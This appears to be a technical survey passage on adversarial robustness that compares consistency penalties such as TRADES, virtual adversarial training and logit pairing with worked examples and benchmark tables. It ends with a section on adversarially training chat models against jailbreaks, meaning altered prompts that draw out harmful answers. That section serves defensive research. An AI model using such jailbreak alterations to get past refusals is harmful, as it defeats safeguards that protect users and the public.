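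The method gives up 13 points of accuracy under attack for a gain under noise of at most three points over PGD training. Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which could lower the accuracy under attack further. They also did not compare the method with training on plain noise, the way to pursue their ideal objective that takes the least compute. A full run of 100 passes takes about 12 hours on one high-end graphics card.

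### Moving the whole data distribution

The penalised search resembles a method that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed in 2018 for distributionally robust optimisation. In that method, the adversary replaces the data distribution with a nearby one, and the learner minimises the average loss under the worst replacement. The method applies a function to the distance each input moves and limits the function's average over the inputs. If the function is the distance itself and the limit is 1, the adversary can move one image in ten by a distance of 10 and leave the other nine alone. In the min-max objective with ε = 1, by contrast, no image can move by more than 1. To make training practical, Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty, so the adversary maximises the loss at x′ minus a multiple of the function's value.

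Other versions leave the images unchanged and shift weight between them. If 10% of images have a loss of 3.0 and the rest 0.1, the average loss is 0.39. An adversary who can triple the weight of any image raises that average to 0.97. The q-norm and the quantile shift weight only between perturbations of the same image, so every image keeps its usual share of the outer average. They offer no protection against a change in which images the system receives, such as a rise in the share of difficult ones.

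### An attacker who can try again

Tolerating rare mistakes is risky when an attacker is looking for them. If a model misclassifies a share p of an image's perturbations, an attacker who draws n perturbations at random finds at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share misclassified | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
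| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

An image with 1% of its perturbations misclassified counts as robust at a tolerance of 1%, but an attacker who tries a hundred perturbations at random will probably succeed. Locking the attacker out after three failures limits the chance of success by guessing to about 3%.

An attacker with a copy of the model can search offline and submit only the perturbation that works. The share of perturbations that fail is therefore almost irrelevant, and the maximum loss is the right quantity to minimise against such an attacker. The CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained with CVaR had strong results under random noise, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.7%.

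## Penalties that ask for consistent outputs

Adversarial training pushes the model to give the original label at the worst neighbour of x. A consistency penalty instead pushes it to give similar outputs at x and at a neighbour x′, whether or not they are right. The training loss then has two parts:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

Here L is the ordinary loss on the unchanged input, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This kind of consistency is unrelated to the consistency of a surrogate loss.

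### How the methods differ

Anyone designing such a penalty has to decide what to compare the neighbour's output with, how to choose the neighbour, and whether to use labels in doing so.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, chose the neighbour by adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel. They were addressing ordinary image processing, such as compression and cropping, rather than attacks. In one example, a network gave the class "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on a nearby frame that looks the same. They computed the label loss only on the unchanged image, because training directly on noisy images made a network underfit. On an image-ranking task, such training lowered the score from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 at the higher of two noise levels. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving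 Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later studied the method as a general alternative to data augmentation.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposes adding a penalty to adversarial training. The network trains on both an image x and its PGD adversarial example x′, each with the original label, and the penalty is the squared distance between their logits. Kannan and colleagues reason that the label alone does not indicate that x′ is more similar to x than to any other image of the same class.

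Virtual adversarial training and TRADES search for the neighbour whose output differs most from the output on x, a search that needs no label. All four methods compare the neighbour's output with the output on x.

| Method | Label loss on | Difference between outputs | Choice of neighbour | Labels needed for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | x | Cross-entropy between the probabilities | Random noise | No |
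| Virtual adversarial training | x | KL divergence | Search for the largest divergence | No |
| Adversarial logit pairing | x and x′ | Squared distance between logits | PGD on the classification loss | Yes |
| TRADES | x | KL divergence | PGD on the divergence | No |

Zheng and colleagues call their measure the KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy, which is larger by the entropy of the output on x. When both outputs give each of two classes 50%, for example, the KL divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 0.69. Stability training therefore discourages uncertain answers as well as inconsistent ones.

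Other methods compare the outputs on neighbours with each other. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe Cons-AT, which makes two altered copies of an image (by cropping it differently, for instance), finds an adversarial example near each copy, and penalises differences between the outputs on the two examples. Their own method blends the two adversarial examples and compares the output on the blend with the outputs on the two copies, blended in the same proportions.

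### Errors and flips

TRADES is based on an identity for the 0-1 error. Since B(x) contains x, an input that the model already gets wrong always counts towards the worst-case error. An input that it gets right counts only if some neighbour receives a different prediction. Therefore

$$\Pr[\exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\ne y]=\Pr[f(x)\ne y]+\Pr[f(x)=y,\ \exists x'\in B(x): f(x')\ne f(x)]$$

The left-hand side is the worst-case error, and the first term on the right is the standard error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, calls the last term the boundary error. Suppose a classifier gets 150 of 1,000 images wrong and an adversary can flip its prediction on 300 of the other 850. Its worst-case error is 15% + 30% = 45%, so its robust accuracy is 55%.

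The boundary error must exclude images that the model already misclassified. *THAT* (2021) leaves out this condition when it restates the decomposition. Without the condition, if the adversary could also flip 100 of the 150 misclassified images, the sum would be 55% instead of 45%.

Adversarial training and consistency penalties have the same target if we count only errors and give both terms, mistakes on x and predictions that flip between x and a neighbour, equal weight. However, they use different surrogate losses. Adversarial training uses one loss, measured at the worst neighbour, while TRADES uses a separate loss for each term, so the designer can weight the two separately.

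With the 0-1 error, this weight can be read as the share w of inputs that an adversary attacks, because the expected error is then the standard error plus w times the boundary error. Compare the classifier above with a second one that gets 100 images wrong and has another 380 that an adversary can flip. The second has a standard accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 52%. On average, it makes fewer mistakes than the first if the adversary attacks less than 62.5% of the inputs, and more if the adversary attacks a larger share.

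### The TRADES objective and algorithm

With smooth losses in place of the two error terms, the objective for several classes is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y|x)+\lambda\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

These losses have different scales from the errors they replace, so λ no longer equals the share of inputs that an adversary attacks. A typical value of λ is 6. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* derives differentiable upper bounds on both error terms and proves that no tighter bounds hold for every data distribution and every classifier. The bounds may still be loose for a particular dataset.

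One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the class probabilities for each unchanged image in the batch.
2. Start the search at a point very close to the image, by adding a little random noise.
3. Take several PGD steps that raise the KL divergence from the output on the unchanged image, projecting back into B(x) each time. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255.
4. Hold the resulting x′ fixed and update the parameters to lower the cross-entropy on x plus λ times the divergence.

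The noise in step 2 is necessary because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at x′ = x. The gradient there is also zero, so without noise the search would never leave x. Danskin's theorem justifies step 4 to the same extent as in ordinary adversarial training, since the search maximises the same quantity that the update lowers.

The divergence sums a term over every class, which may be a drawback when there are many. *THAT* argues that classes with almost no probability then account for most of the penalty, although people often ignore these classes in practice.

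### Searching without a label

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed a similar penalty four years before TRADES. Virtual adversarial training mainly aimed to improve accuracy on unchanged inputs, particularly when few training examples have labels. It treats the model's current output on x as a "virtual" label, so the penalty can also use unlabelled inputs. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a fuller account of the method, argues that this output should be close to the true probabilities when there are many labelled examples.

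Miyato and colleagues illustrate the effect with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points on a plane. Early in training, the boundary between the classes ran through clusters of points, and the penalty was high for points near it. Training the network to reduce the penalty moved the boundary away from the points, so the network tended to give a whole cluster the same label.

The search looks for the perturbation r, with Euclidean length at most ε, that causes the largest divergence. Because the gradient is zero at r = 0, the straight-line approximation behind the fast gradient sign method gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the next term of the expansion:

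$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x+r)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,r^{\top}Hr$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to r. The right-hand side is largest when r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the output is most sensitive. An image has too many pixel values for an exact calculation, so the algorithm uses power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
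2. Move from x by a tiny distance ξ in that direction (10⁻⁶ in the experiments) and compute the gradient of the divergence there. This gradient is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then set r = εd.

Multiplying by H stretches d most along the most sensitive direction. Suppose there are only two directions, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, and ε = 1. If d starts halfway between them, the divergence is 2.5. One iteration raises it to 4.45, close to the maximum of 4.5.

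One iteration was also enough in the experiments, which surprised Miyato and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that H has few non-zero eigenvalues. The probabilities of ten classes add up to one, so they can change in only nine independent ways, and H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues even if the image has 3,072 pixel values. The first multiplication removes every direction that has no effect on the output. With one iteration, each update takes three backward passes, compared with eight for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

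The same approximation shows why a penalty on random neighbours is weak. As Miyato and colleagues note, the searched penalty depends on the largest eigenvalue of H, while the random one depends on the sum of the eigenvalues. For perturbations of equal length, the random penalty is ½ε² times the average eigenvalue, which is at most 0.3% of the largest if at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero. A network can therefore have a small penalty under random noise and still be very sensitive in the direction an adversary would choose.

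Virtual adversarial training and TRADES, which both search for the neighbour of x, also differ in which outputs they update. Virtual adversarial training holds the output on x fixed and moves the neighbour's output towards it, whereas TRADES moves both outputs towards each other.

### What the weight changes

The effect of λ is easiest to see in the two-point example, where the adversary can swap inputs a and b, whose true class-1 probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. Suppose that the label loss is the squared difference between the label (0 or 1) and the model's probability of class 1, and that the penalty is the squared difference between the model's two probabilities. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

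$$\tfrac12(p_a-0.9)^2+\tfrac12(p_b-0.4)^2+\lambda\,(p_a-p_b)^2$$

The best model keeps the average of the two probabilities at 0.65, because the penalty depends only on the gap g between them. Substituting p_a = 0.65 + g/2 and p_b = 0.65 − g/2 and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g=\frac{0.5}{1+4\lambda}$$

| Weight λ | p_a | p_b | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
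| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.525 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 65% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 65% | 65% |

The prediction at b changes when λ passes 1/6. Below that point, the penalty moves the probabilities away from the truth without improving robust accuracy. Above it, increasing λ further changes the probabilities but not the predictions. The min-max objective has no weight like λ. As λ grows, the penalised model approaches the min-max solution, which is 0.65 at both inputs.

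A designer can also weight adversarial training by mixing the worst-case loss with the ordinary loss. Kannan and colleagues found that an equal mix worked better than the min-max objective alone. In the two-point example with squared loss, an equal mix still gives 0.65 at both inputs. The two probabilities start to differ only when the ordinary loss has about 1.8 times the weight of the worst-case loss, and the two predictions differ only when it has more than 6.5 times the weight.

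### How close the two objectives are

Pang and colleagues prove that the two objectives are related by more than their common 0-1 target if D is a distance metric, which means that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Let M be the min-max objective R_usual with D in place of the KL divergence, and let T be the TRADES objective with D in both of its terms. For every λ of at least 1,

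$$M\;\le\;T\;\le\;(1+2\lambda)\,M$$

The proof uses three distances for each input x. Let e be the distance between the truth and the model's output at x. Let s be the largest distance between the model's outputs at x and at a neighbour of x, and let m be the largest distance between the truth at x and the model's output at a neighbour. M is the average of m, and T is the average of e + λs.

1. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the truth at x to the model's output at a neighbour is at most e + s. So m ≤ e + s, which is at most e + λs when λ ≥ 1.
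2. Similarly, the distance from the model's output at x to its output at a neighbour is at most e + m, so s ≤ e + m.
3. Since B(x) contains x, e is at most m. Then s is at most 2m, and e + λs is at most (1 + 2λ)m.

In the two-point example, the model with probabilities of 0.775 and 0.525 has e = 0.125, s = 0.25 and m = 0.375 at both inputs when distance is the difference in the probability of class 1. With λ = 1, T is 0.375, which equals the lower bound. With λ = 6, T is 1.625 and the upper bound is 4.875.

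By the theorem, if either objective goes to zero, so does the other. But the true probabilities vary within the perturbation sets here, so neither objective can reach zero. At λ = 6 the bounds differ by a factor of 13, so the model with the lower TRADES objective may well have the higher min-max objective.

The theorem also does not cover the usual version of TRADES, because the KL divergence is not a distance metric. Suppose the label at x is certainly class 1, and the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 at x and 0.01 at the worst neighbour. The min-max loss is 4.61. With λ = 1, the TRADES loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.31, half of what the theorem would require. The squared error that Pang and colleagues chose for training is not a distance metric either.

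### Agreement without a right answer

A model that gives the same output for every input has a consistency penalty of zero. Only the label loss prevents this, and it doesn't prevent the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its scores. Suppose there are two classes, class 1 is correct, and the scores are (2, 0) at x and (0, 1) at its worst neighbour. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the scores by 0.1.

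| | Original scores | Scores × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class at x | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted class at x′ | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-entropy at x | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| KL penalty | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| TRADES loss, λ = 1 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Squared distance between logits | 5 | 0.05 |
| Worst-case cross-entropy | 1.31 | 0.74 |

The TRADES loss falls by more than a third, but the adversarial example remains. Adversarial training has the same weakness because the worst-case cross-entropy also falls. The penalty itself, however, nearly vanishes, so a small penalty is poor evidence of robustness unless the scores are of a reasonable size.

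*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) similarly argues that adversarial logit pairing works partly by penalising large logits. Kannan and colleagues also tested a method they called clean logit pairing, which penalises the difference between the logits of two random training images, usually from different classes. (The method of the same name in the earlier comparison under random noise used an adversarial neighbour.) They were surprised that this seemed to make networks robust, and suspected that smaller logits were the reason. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that clean logit pairing only made adversarial examples harder for gradient searches to find. A few months earlier, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) had defeated a network trained with adversarial logit pairing in *Evaluating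 and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

When the model is wrong at x, the penalty can spread the mistake to nearby inputs. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.3 at x, 0.2 at one neighbour and 0.6 at another. Adversarial training picks the neighbour at 0.2 and raises the probability there. TRADES picks the neighbour at 0.6, where the model is right, because the output there differs most from the output at x. The penalty then pulls the correct output at that neighbour towards the wrong output at x. It also pulls the output at x towards the correct one, as does the label loss, so the harm may be temporary. Virtual adversarial training has neither correction on an unlabelled input, because it holds the output at x fixed and has no label loss there.

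If a permitted perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a consistency penalty still pushes the model towards the same output on both images, just as adversarial training trains the model to give both the same label. With a moderate penalty weight, the model can still classify both correctly if the training data contain such a 5 labelled as a 5, as the two-point example shows for λ = 0.1. But an image made by an adversary normally has no label of its own in the training data, so no label loss on that image counteracts the penalty.

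The penalty can also be too strict when both inputs have the same correct class. If the true probabilities of class 1 are 0.9 and 0.6, class 1 is the right prediction for both inputs, but a penalty weight of 1 reduces the gap between the model's probabilities from 0.3 to 0.06. Pang and colleagues call the requirement of equal probabilities "an overcorrection towards smoothness", since robustness only requires the predicted class to stay the same.

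In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues extend this argument to the network's internal layers. They propose that a perturbation should change the internal response in proportion to its size, as long as the predicted class stays the same. In support, they identified CIFAR-10 training images whose predictions an adversary could flip with a perturbation of less than 0.8/255. Weakening the perturbations of these images during training barely changed the network's robustness, whereas weakening those of the other images reduced it considerably. Strict agreement near the decision boundary may therefore bring little robustness, although this experiment used a single small network and varied the perturbations in adversarial training, not the weight of a consistency penalty.

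## Experiments comparing the two approaches on images

Three papers report results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and, separately, with TRADES, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Two of them also test MART, a hybrid method from 2020. Like adversarial training, MART trains on the adversarial example x′ with the original label, but it adds a KL penalty between the outputs at x and x′. The penalty has more weight when the model assigns a low probability to the correct class of x. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy.

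| Comparison | Attack | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 82.5% / 48.4% | 81.5% / 49.1% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues (*Robust Alignment*) | AutoAttack | 82.9% / 46.7% | 79.7% / 47.6% | 77.9% / 46.7% |
| Robey and colleagues | APGD | 83.7% / 44.4% | 81.6% / 43.3% | 78.8% / 45.0% |

Pang and colleagues averaged five runs and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD on separate validation images. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. Robey and colleagues also chose checkpoints using held-out images, but did not report how much their results varied across repeated runs.

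Compared with PGD training, TRADES gains 0.7 to 0.9 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack and loses 1.0 to 3.3 points of standard accuracy. Chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gain, because the robust accuracies that Pang and colleagues measured have a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points between runs. PGD training still makes fewer mistakes overall unless an adversary attacks more than 57% of the inputs, based on Pang and colleagues' figures, or more than 79%, based on Wang and colleagues' figures.

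These differences are too small to show that one approach is better in general. The two papers' figures for PGD training differ by 1.7 points under AutoAttack, which is more than the gap between the methods in either paper. When Pang and colleagues used squared error instead of KL divergence, the two methods tied on robust accuracy and TRADES had higher standard accuracy. The ranking also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 beat their TRADES-trained one on both standard accuracy (56.6% against 55.4%) and robust accuracy (25.0% against 24.5%).

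The ranking in the last row depends on the attack. TRADES leads PGD training by 1.9 points against 40-step PGD and by 0.7 against the margin attack, but trails by 1.0 against APGD. Each network's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks is 43.6% for PGD training, 43.3% for TRADES and 44.8% for MART. PGD training and TRADES are about level, while MART gains about a point of robust accuracy but loses 4.9 points of standard accuracy. The penalties made more difference late in training. Between the best checkpoint and the last, the lowest accuracy fell by 4.2 points for PGD training, 3.7 for MART and 2.4 for TRADES.

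### Changing the weight of the penalty

A comparison at one penalty weight tests only one version of TRADES. Pang and colleagues varied the weight λ, which they call β, when training a WideResNet-28-10 with a million generated images and the squared error.

| Penalty weight | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.6% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 61.1% |
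| 3 | 88.6% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 60.1% |

Lowering the weight from 6 to 4 raises standard accuracy by 1.3 points without reducing robust accuracy. Lowering it from 4 to 2 raises standard accuracy by another 1.4 points but reduces robust accuracy by 1.0 point. This second change reduces the total number of mistakes if an adversary attacks less than 59% of the inputs.

Changing the weight shifts standard accuracy by up to 2.6 points, while PGD training and TRADES differed by 1.0 point on ResNet-18. Some of the differences between the two approaches could therefore come from the choice of weight. Pang and colleagues note that earlier experiments found robust accuracy more sensitive to the weight, and they link their result to the large network and the generated images. The same sweep on a ResNet-18 without extra data might show a steeper trade-off between standard and robust accuracy.

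### Adversarial logit pairing

The largest early claim for a consistency penalty was for adversarial logit pairing. Kannan and colleagues reported in 2018 that it raised ImageNet accuracy from 1.5% to 27.9% under PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255. The attacks were designed to make the network predict a particular wrong class.

Within months, Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network trained this way under the same conditions and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. They also used PGD, but ran it until it stopped making progress. Mosbach and colleagues tested the method in several settings and found that it can add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. The measured accuracy depended heavily on how they set up PGD.

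A penalty can produce this result because training measures it only at the neighbour the search finds. Suppose class 1 is correct and the logits are (2, 0) over most of B(x), but (0, 2) in one corner. A search that starts in the flat part has no slope to follow, so it returns a point with logits (2, 0). The penalty there is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.13. In the corner, the squared distance between the logits is 8 and the cross-entropy is 2.13, but neither number enters the training loss.

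Flattening the region that the search can reach lowers the penalty as well as removing the mistake would. Adversarial training can fail in the same way, as it has with networks trained on one-step examples, but a penalty adds pressure towards flatness. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around several images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it lower and bumpier close to the input, which slows a gradient search. They also point out that Kannan and colleagues trained on adversarial examples aimed at particular wrong classes. A search for such examples can miss a perturbation that leads to another wrong class, so it approximates the inner maximum less well.

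### Rotations and translations

Hidden mistakes are much less of a problem when the adversary has few choices. Small rotations and translations have only three parameters, the angle and the two shifts. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. They counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all 775 combinations on a grid. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly.

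The experiments used ResNet-32 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with results averaged over five runs. Worst-case training used the transformation with the highest loss out of ten random transformations of each image. The penalty used the one whose output differed most from the output on the original image.

| Training | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
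|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random transformations | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary loss plus KL penalty, worst of ten | 96.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Worst-of-ten loss plus KL penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary loss plus KL penalty, one random transformation | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |

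The third row is the min-max objective, and the fourth is TRADES with transformations in place of pixel changes. The penalty gives clearly higher robust accuracy than the min-max objective, by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on SVHN. Adding the penalty to worst-case training raised both standard and robust accuracy on SVHN, though the gain in standard accuracy was tiny unless the penalty was the squared distance between logits, which brought it to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

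Yang and colleagues chose the penalty weight by robust accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised methods. But those methods beat the unpenalised ones over a wide range of weights, and this choice alone is unlikely to explain a six-point difference. Adversarial logit pairing also helped, reaching 75.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. There are few places in the grid where a mistake could go unnoticed.

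Training with a penalty on a single random transformation did better than training on the worst of ten transformations without a penalty, and it used a fraction of the compute. The transformations have only three parameters, so random draws soon cover most of the set. Random draws are far less useful for pixel changes.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, robustness to transformations need not conflict with accuracy. They group the images so that each belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions, and the adversary can replace any image with another from its set.

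1. The adversary has the same options for every image in a set, so a difference in the model's outputs within the set can only help the adversary.
2. A model that minimises the worst-case loss therefore gives one output throughout each set.
3. If the probabilities of the labels are also the same throughout each set, the model with the lowest ordinary loss can give one output per set too.
4. The worst-case and ordinary losses then have a common minimiser.

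In the two-point example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, step 3 fails because the adversary can swap inputs with different right answers. Pixel budgets do not divide images into separate sets, since B(x) overlaps with the sets of nearby images. The sets also overlap in the rotation experiments, contrary to the theory, because the network must withstand 30 degrees of rotation from every starting image and two such rotations add up to 60 degrees. SVHN fits the assumptions better than CIFAR-10, since house numbers appear at many angles in the original photographs.

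The best measure of disagreement is less clear. The KL divergence did slightly better than the squared distance between logits in these experiments, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, found the opposite with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained each network on original images and one altered version of each, then tested it on several versions and counted the worst result for each image.

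| Change to the images | Augmentation only | With squared logit distance | With KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 76.5% | 79.4% | 75.6% |
| Rotation, up to 60 degrees | 49.0% | 51.1% | 46.6% |
| Contrast | 77.7% | 83.4% | 79.5% |

The squared distance lowered standard accuracy from 86.3% to 82.0% for texture and from 81.1% to 78.1% for rotation, although the rotation figures vary by more than two points between runs.

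The same paper introduces a separate score for invariance, which measures how often the outputs nearest to an image's output belong to altered versions of that image. Robustness and invariance can differ greatly. On MNIST with changed textures, one method reached 98.8% worst-case accuracy but an invariance score of 35.0%. A network can thus label every version of a digit correctly without producing similar outputs for those versions.

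### Unlabelled images and augmented views

Training with a consistency penalty can also use unlabelled images. Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added unlabelled ones. This raised robust accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

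Their method replaces the missing label with either the model's current output on the unchanged image, which gives a consistency penalty, or a fixed label predicted by an ordinary classifier, as in robust self-training. The gain therefore shows the value of unlabelled data more than the value of penalties. The same is true of a theorem in *Robust Alignment*, where Wang and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap between standard and robust generalisation. They call their method consistency regularisation, but it trains on predicted labels.

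Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, found that varied image augmentation reduces robust overfitting by itself. Without any augmentation, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training. To reduce overfitting further, they added the Cons-AT penalty, which compares the model's outputs on two attacked views of each image.

With a PreAct-ResNet-18, adversarial training with the same augmentation reached 85.4% standard accuracy and 55.2% robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The penalty raised these figures to 86.5% and 56.4%. Penalising differences between the unattacked views instead raised standard accuracy to 88.0% but lowered robust accuracy to 53.1%. Attacking only one of the views gave 53.2% robust accuracy. Agreement between unattacked views evidently helps with ordinary images, but it does not protect against an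 attack left out of the comparison.

Wang and colleagues later retrained the method using code based on Tack and colleagues' and tested the best checkpoints with AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, the method beat PGD training by 1.0 point of robust accuracy and 0.5 points of standard accuracy. On WideResNet-28-10, it scored slightly lower on both measures. Its benefit is therefore modest when early stopping already limits overfitting.

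### New penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing penalties. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) starts from a fast form of adversarial training whose search takes only one or two steps. This method penalises the squared distance between the outputs at the search's starting point and end point. *RegMix* replaces that penalty with two KL divergences, one in each direction and weighted unequally, and adds a third term comparing the output at the end point with the output on the unchanged image.

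*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, combines its penalty on blended images with weaker perturbations for images close to the decision boundary. The table shows each method's lead over PGD training, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Wang and colleagues measured every row using 100 steps of PGD, except the last, which Liu and Ojha measured using 50.

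| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | −3.3 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| MART | −5.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Cons-AT | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Robust Alignment, basic version | +0.8 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Robust Alignment, version based on MART | −3.2 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| RegMix, full version | −2.6 | +4.6 | +0.9 |

Every penalty looks better under PGD than under AutoAttack, where MART's lead disappears and RegMix keeps only a fifth of its lead. Part of what these methods gain under PGD is probably resistance to that particular search, as happened more severely with adversarial logit pairing. Both papers' final figures come from AutoAttack, a reasonably strong test, but they support gains of only about one point.

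Liu and Ojha do not compare RegMix with TRADES or MART and report no repeated runs. Compared with the fast method it builds on, the full version of RegMix gains 0.35 points under AutoAttack and loses 1.5 points of standard accuracy. On a WideResNet-34-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255, RegMix's best checkpoint reached 34.6% under AutoAttack and the older method's reached 34.8%, although Liu and Ojha write that RegMix also improves defence against stronger attacks. RegMix lost much less of this accuracy late in training. Its last checkpoint reached 34.3%, compared with 26.7% for the older method.

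The evidence for Robust Alignment is stronger, because its basic version improves on PGD training in both standard and robust accuracy, and the figures average three runs. On ResNet-18 it also beats TRADES on both measures, but its lead over Cons-AT in robust accuracy is only 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. On a WideResNet-28-10, it matches PGD training in standard accuracy (87.5%) and nearly matches TRADES in robust accuracy (51.8% against 51.9%).

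Wang and colleagues also compare the basic version of Robust Alignment with published results from nine other methods on CIFAR-100. Three of these have higher robust accuracy and three others have higher standard accuracy, but Robust Alignment has the highest average of the two. When they added their method to a stronger training recipe on CIFAR-10, a PreAct-ResNet-18 reached 82.8% standard and 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for the best earlier method in that comparison. By contrast, adding generated images accompanied a rise of more than 13 points in robust accuracy for a much larger network.

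## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get an answer by rewording a request or adding text to it. These altered prompts, known as jailbreaks, are the adversarial examples for language models. Adversarial training can use them the same way it uses altered images.

### The objective for a model that writes text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text y gives π_θ(y|x), the probability that a model with parameters θ answers prompt x with y. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the min-max objective as

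$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in A(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde x)}\,h(x,y)\Big]$$

Here D is a distribution of harmful requests, and A(x) is the set of altered prompts that keep the harmful aim of x. The function h(x, y) is 1 if the answer y helps with the original request x and 0 otherwise. The objective is therefore the probability of a harmful answer under the worst alteration, averaged over requests.

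Like the 0-1 error, h gives gradient methods nothing to work with, so training needs a surrogate. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\,|\,x+\delta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\,|\,x+\delta)$$

where y_harm is one fixed harmful answer and y_refuse is a refusal. The perturbation δ changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. The inner search raises this loss, and the outer step lowers it by making the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable. Unlike the cross-entropy, the loss has no lower limit, so training can go on reducing it long after the harmful answer has become negligibly rare.

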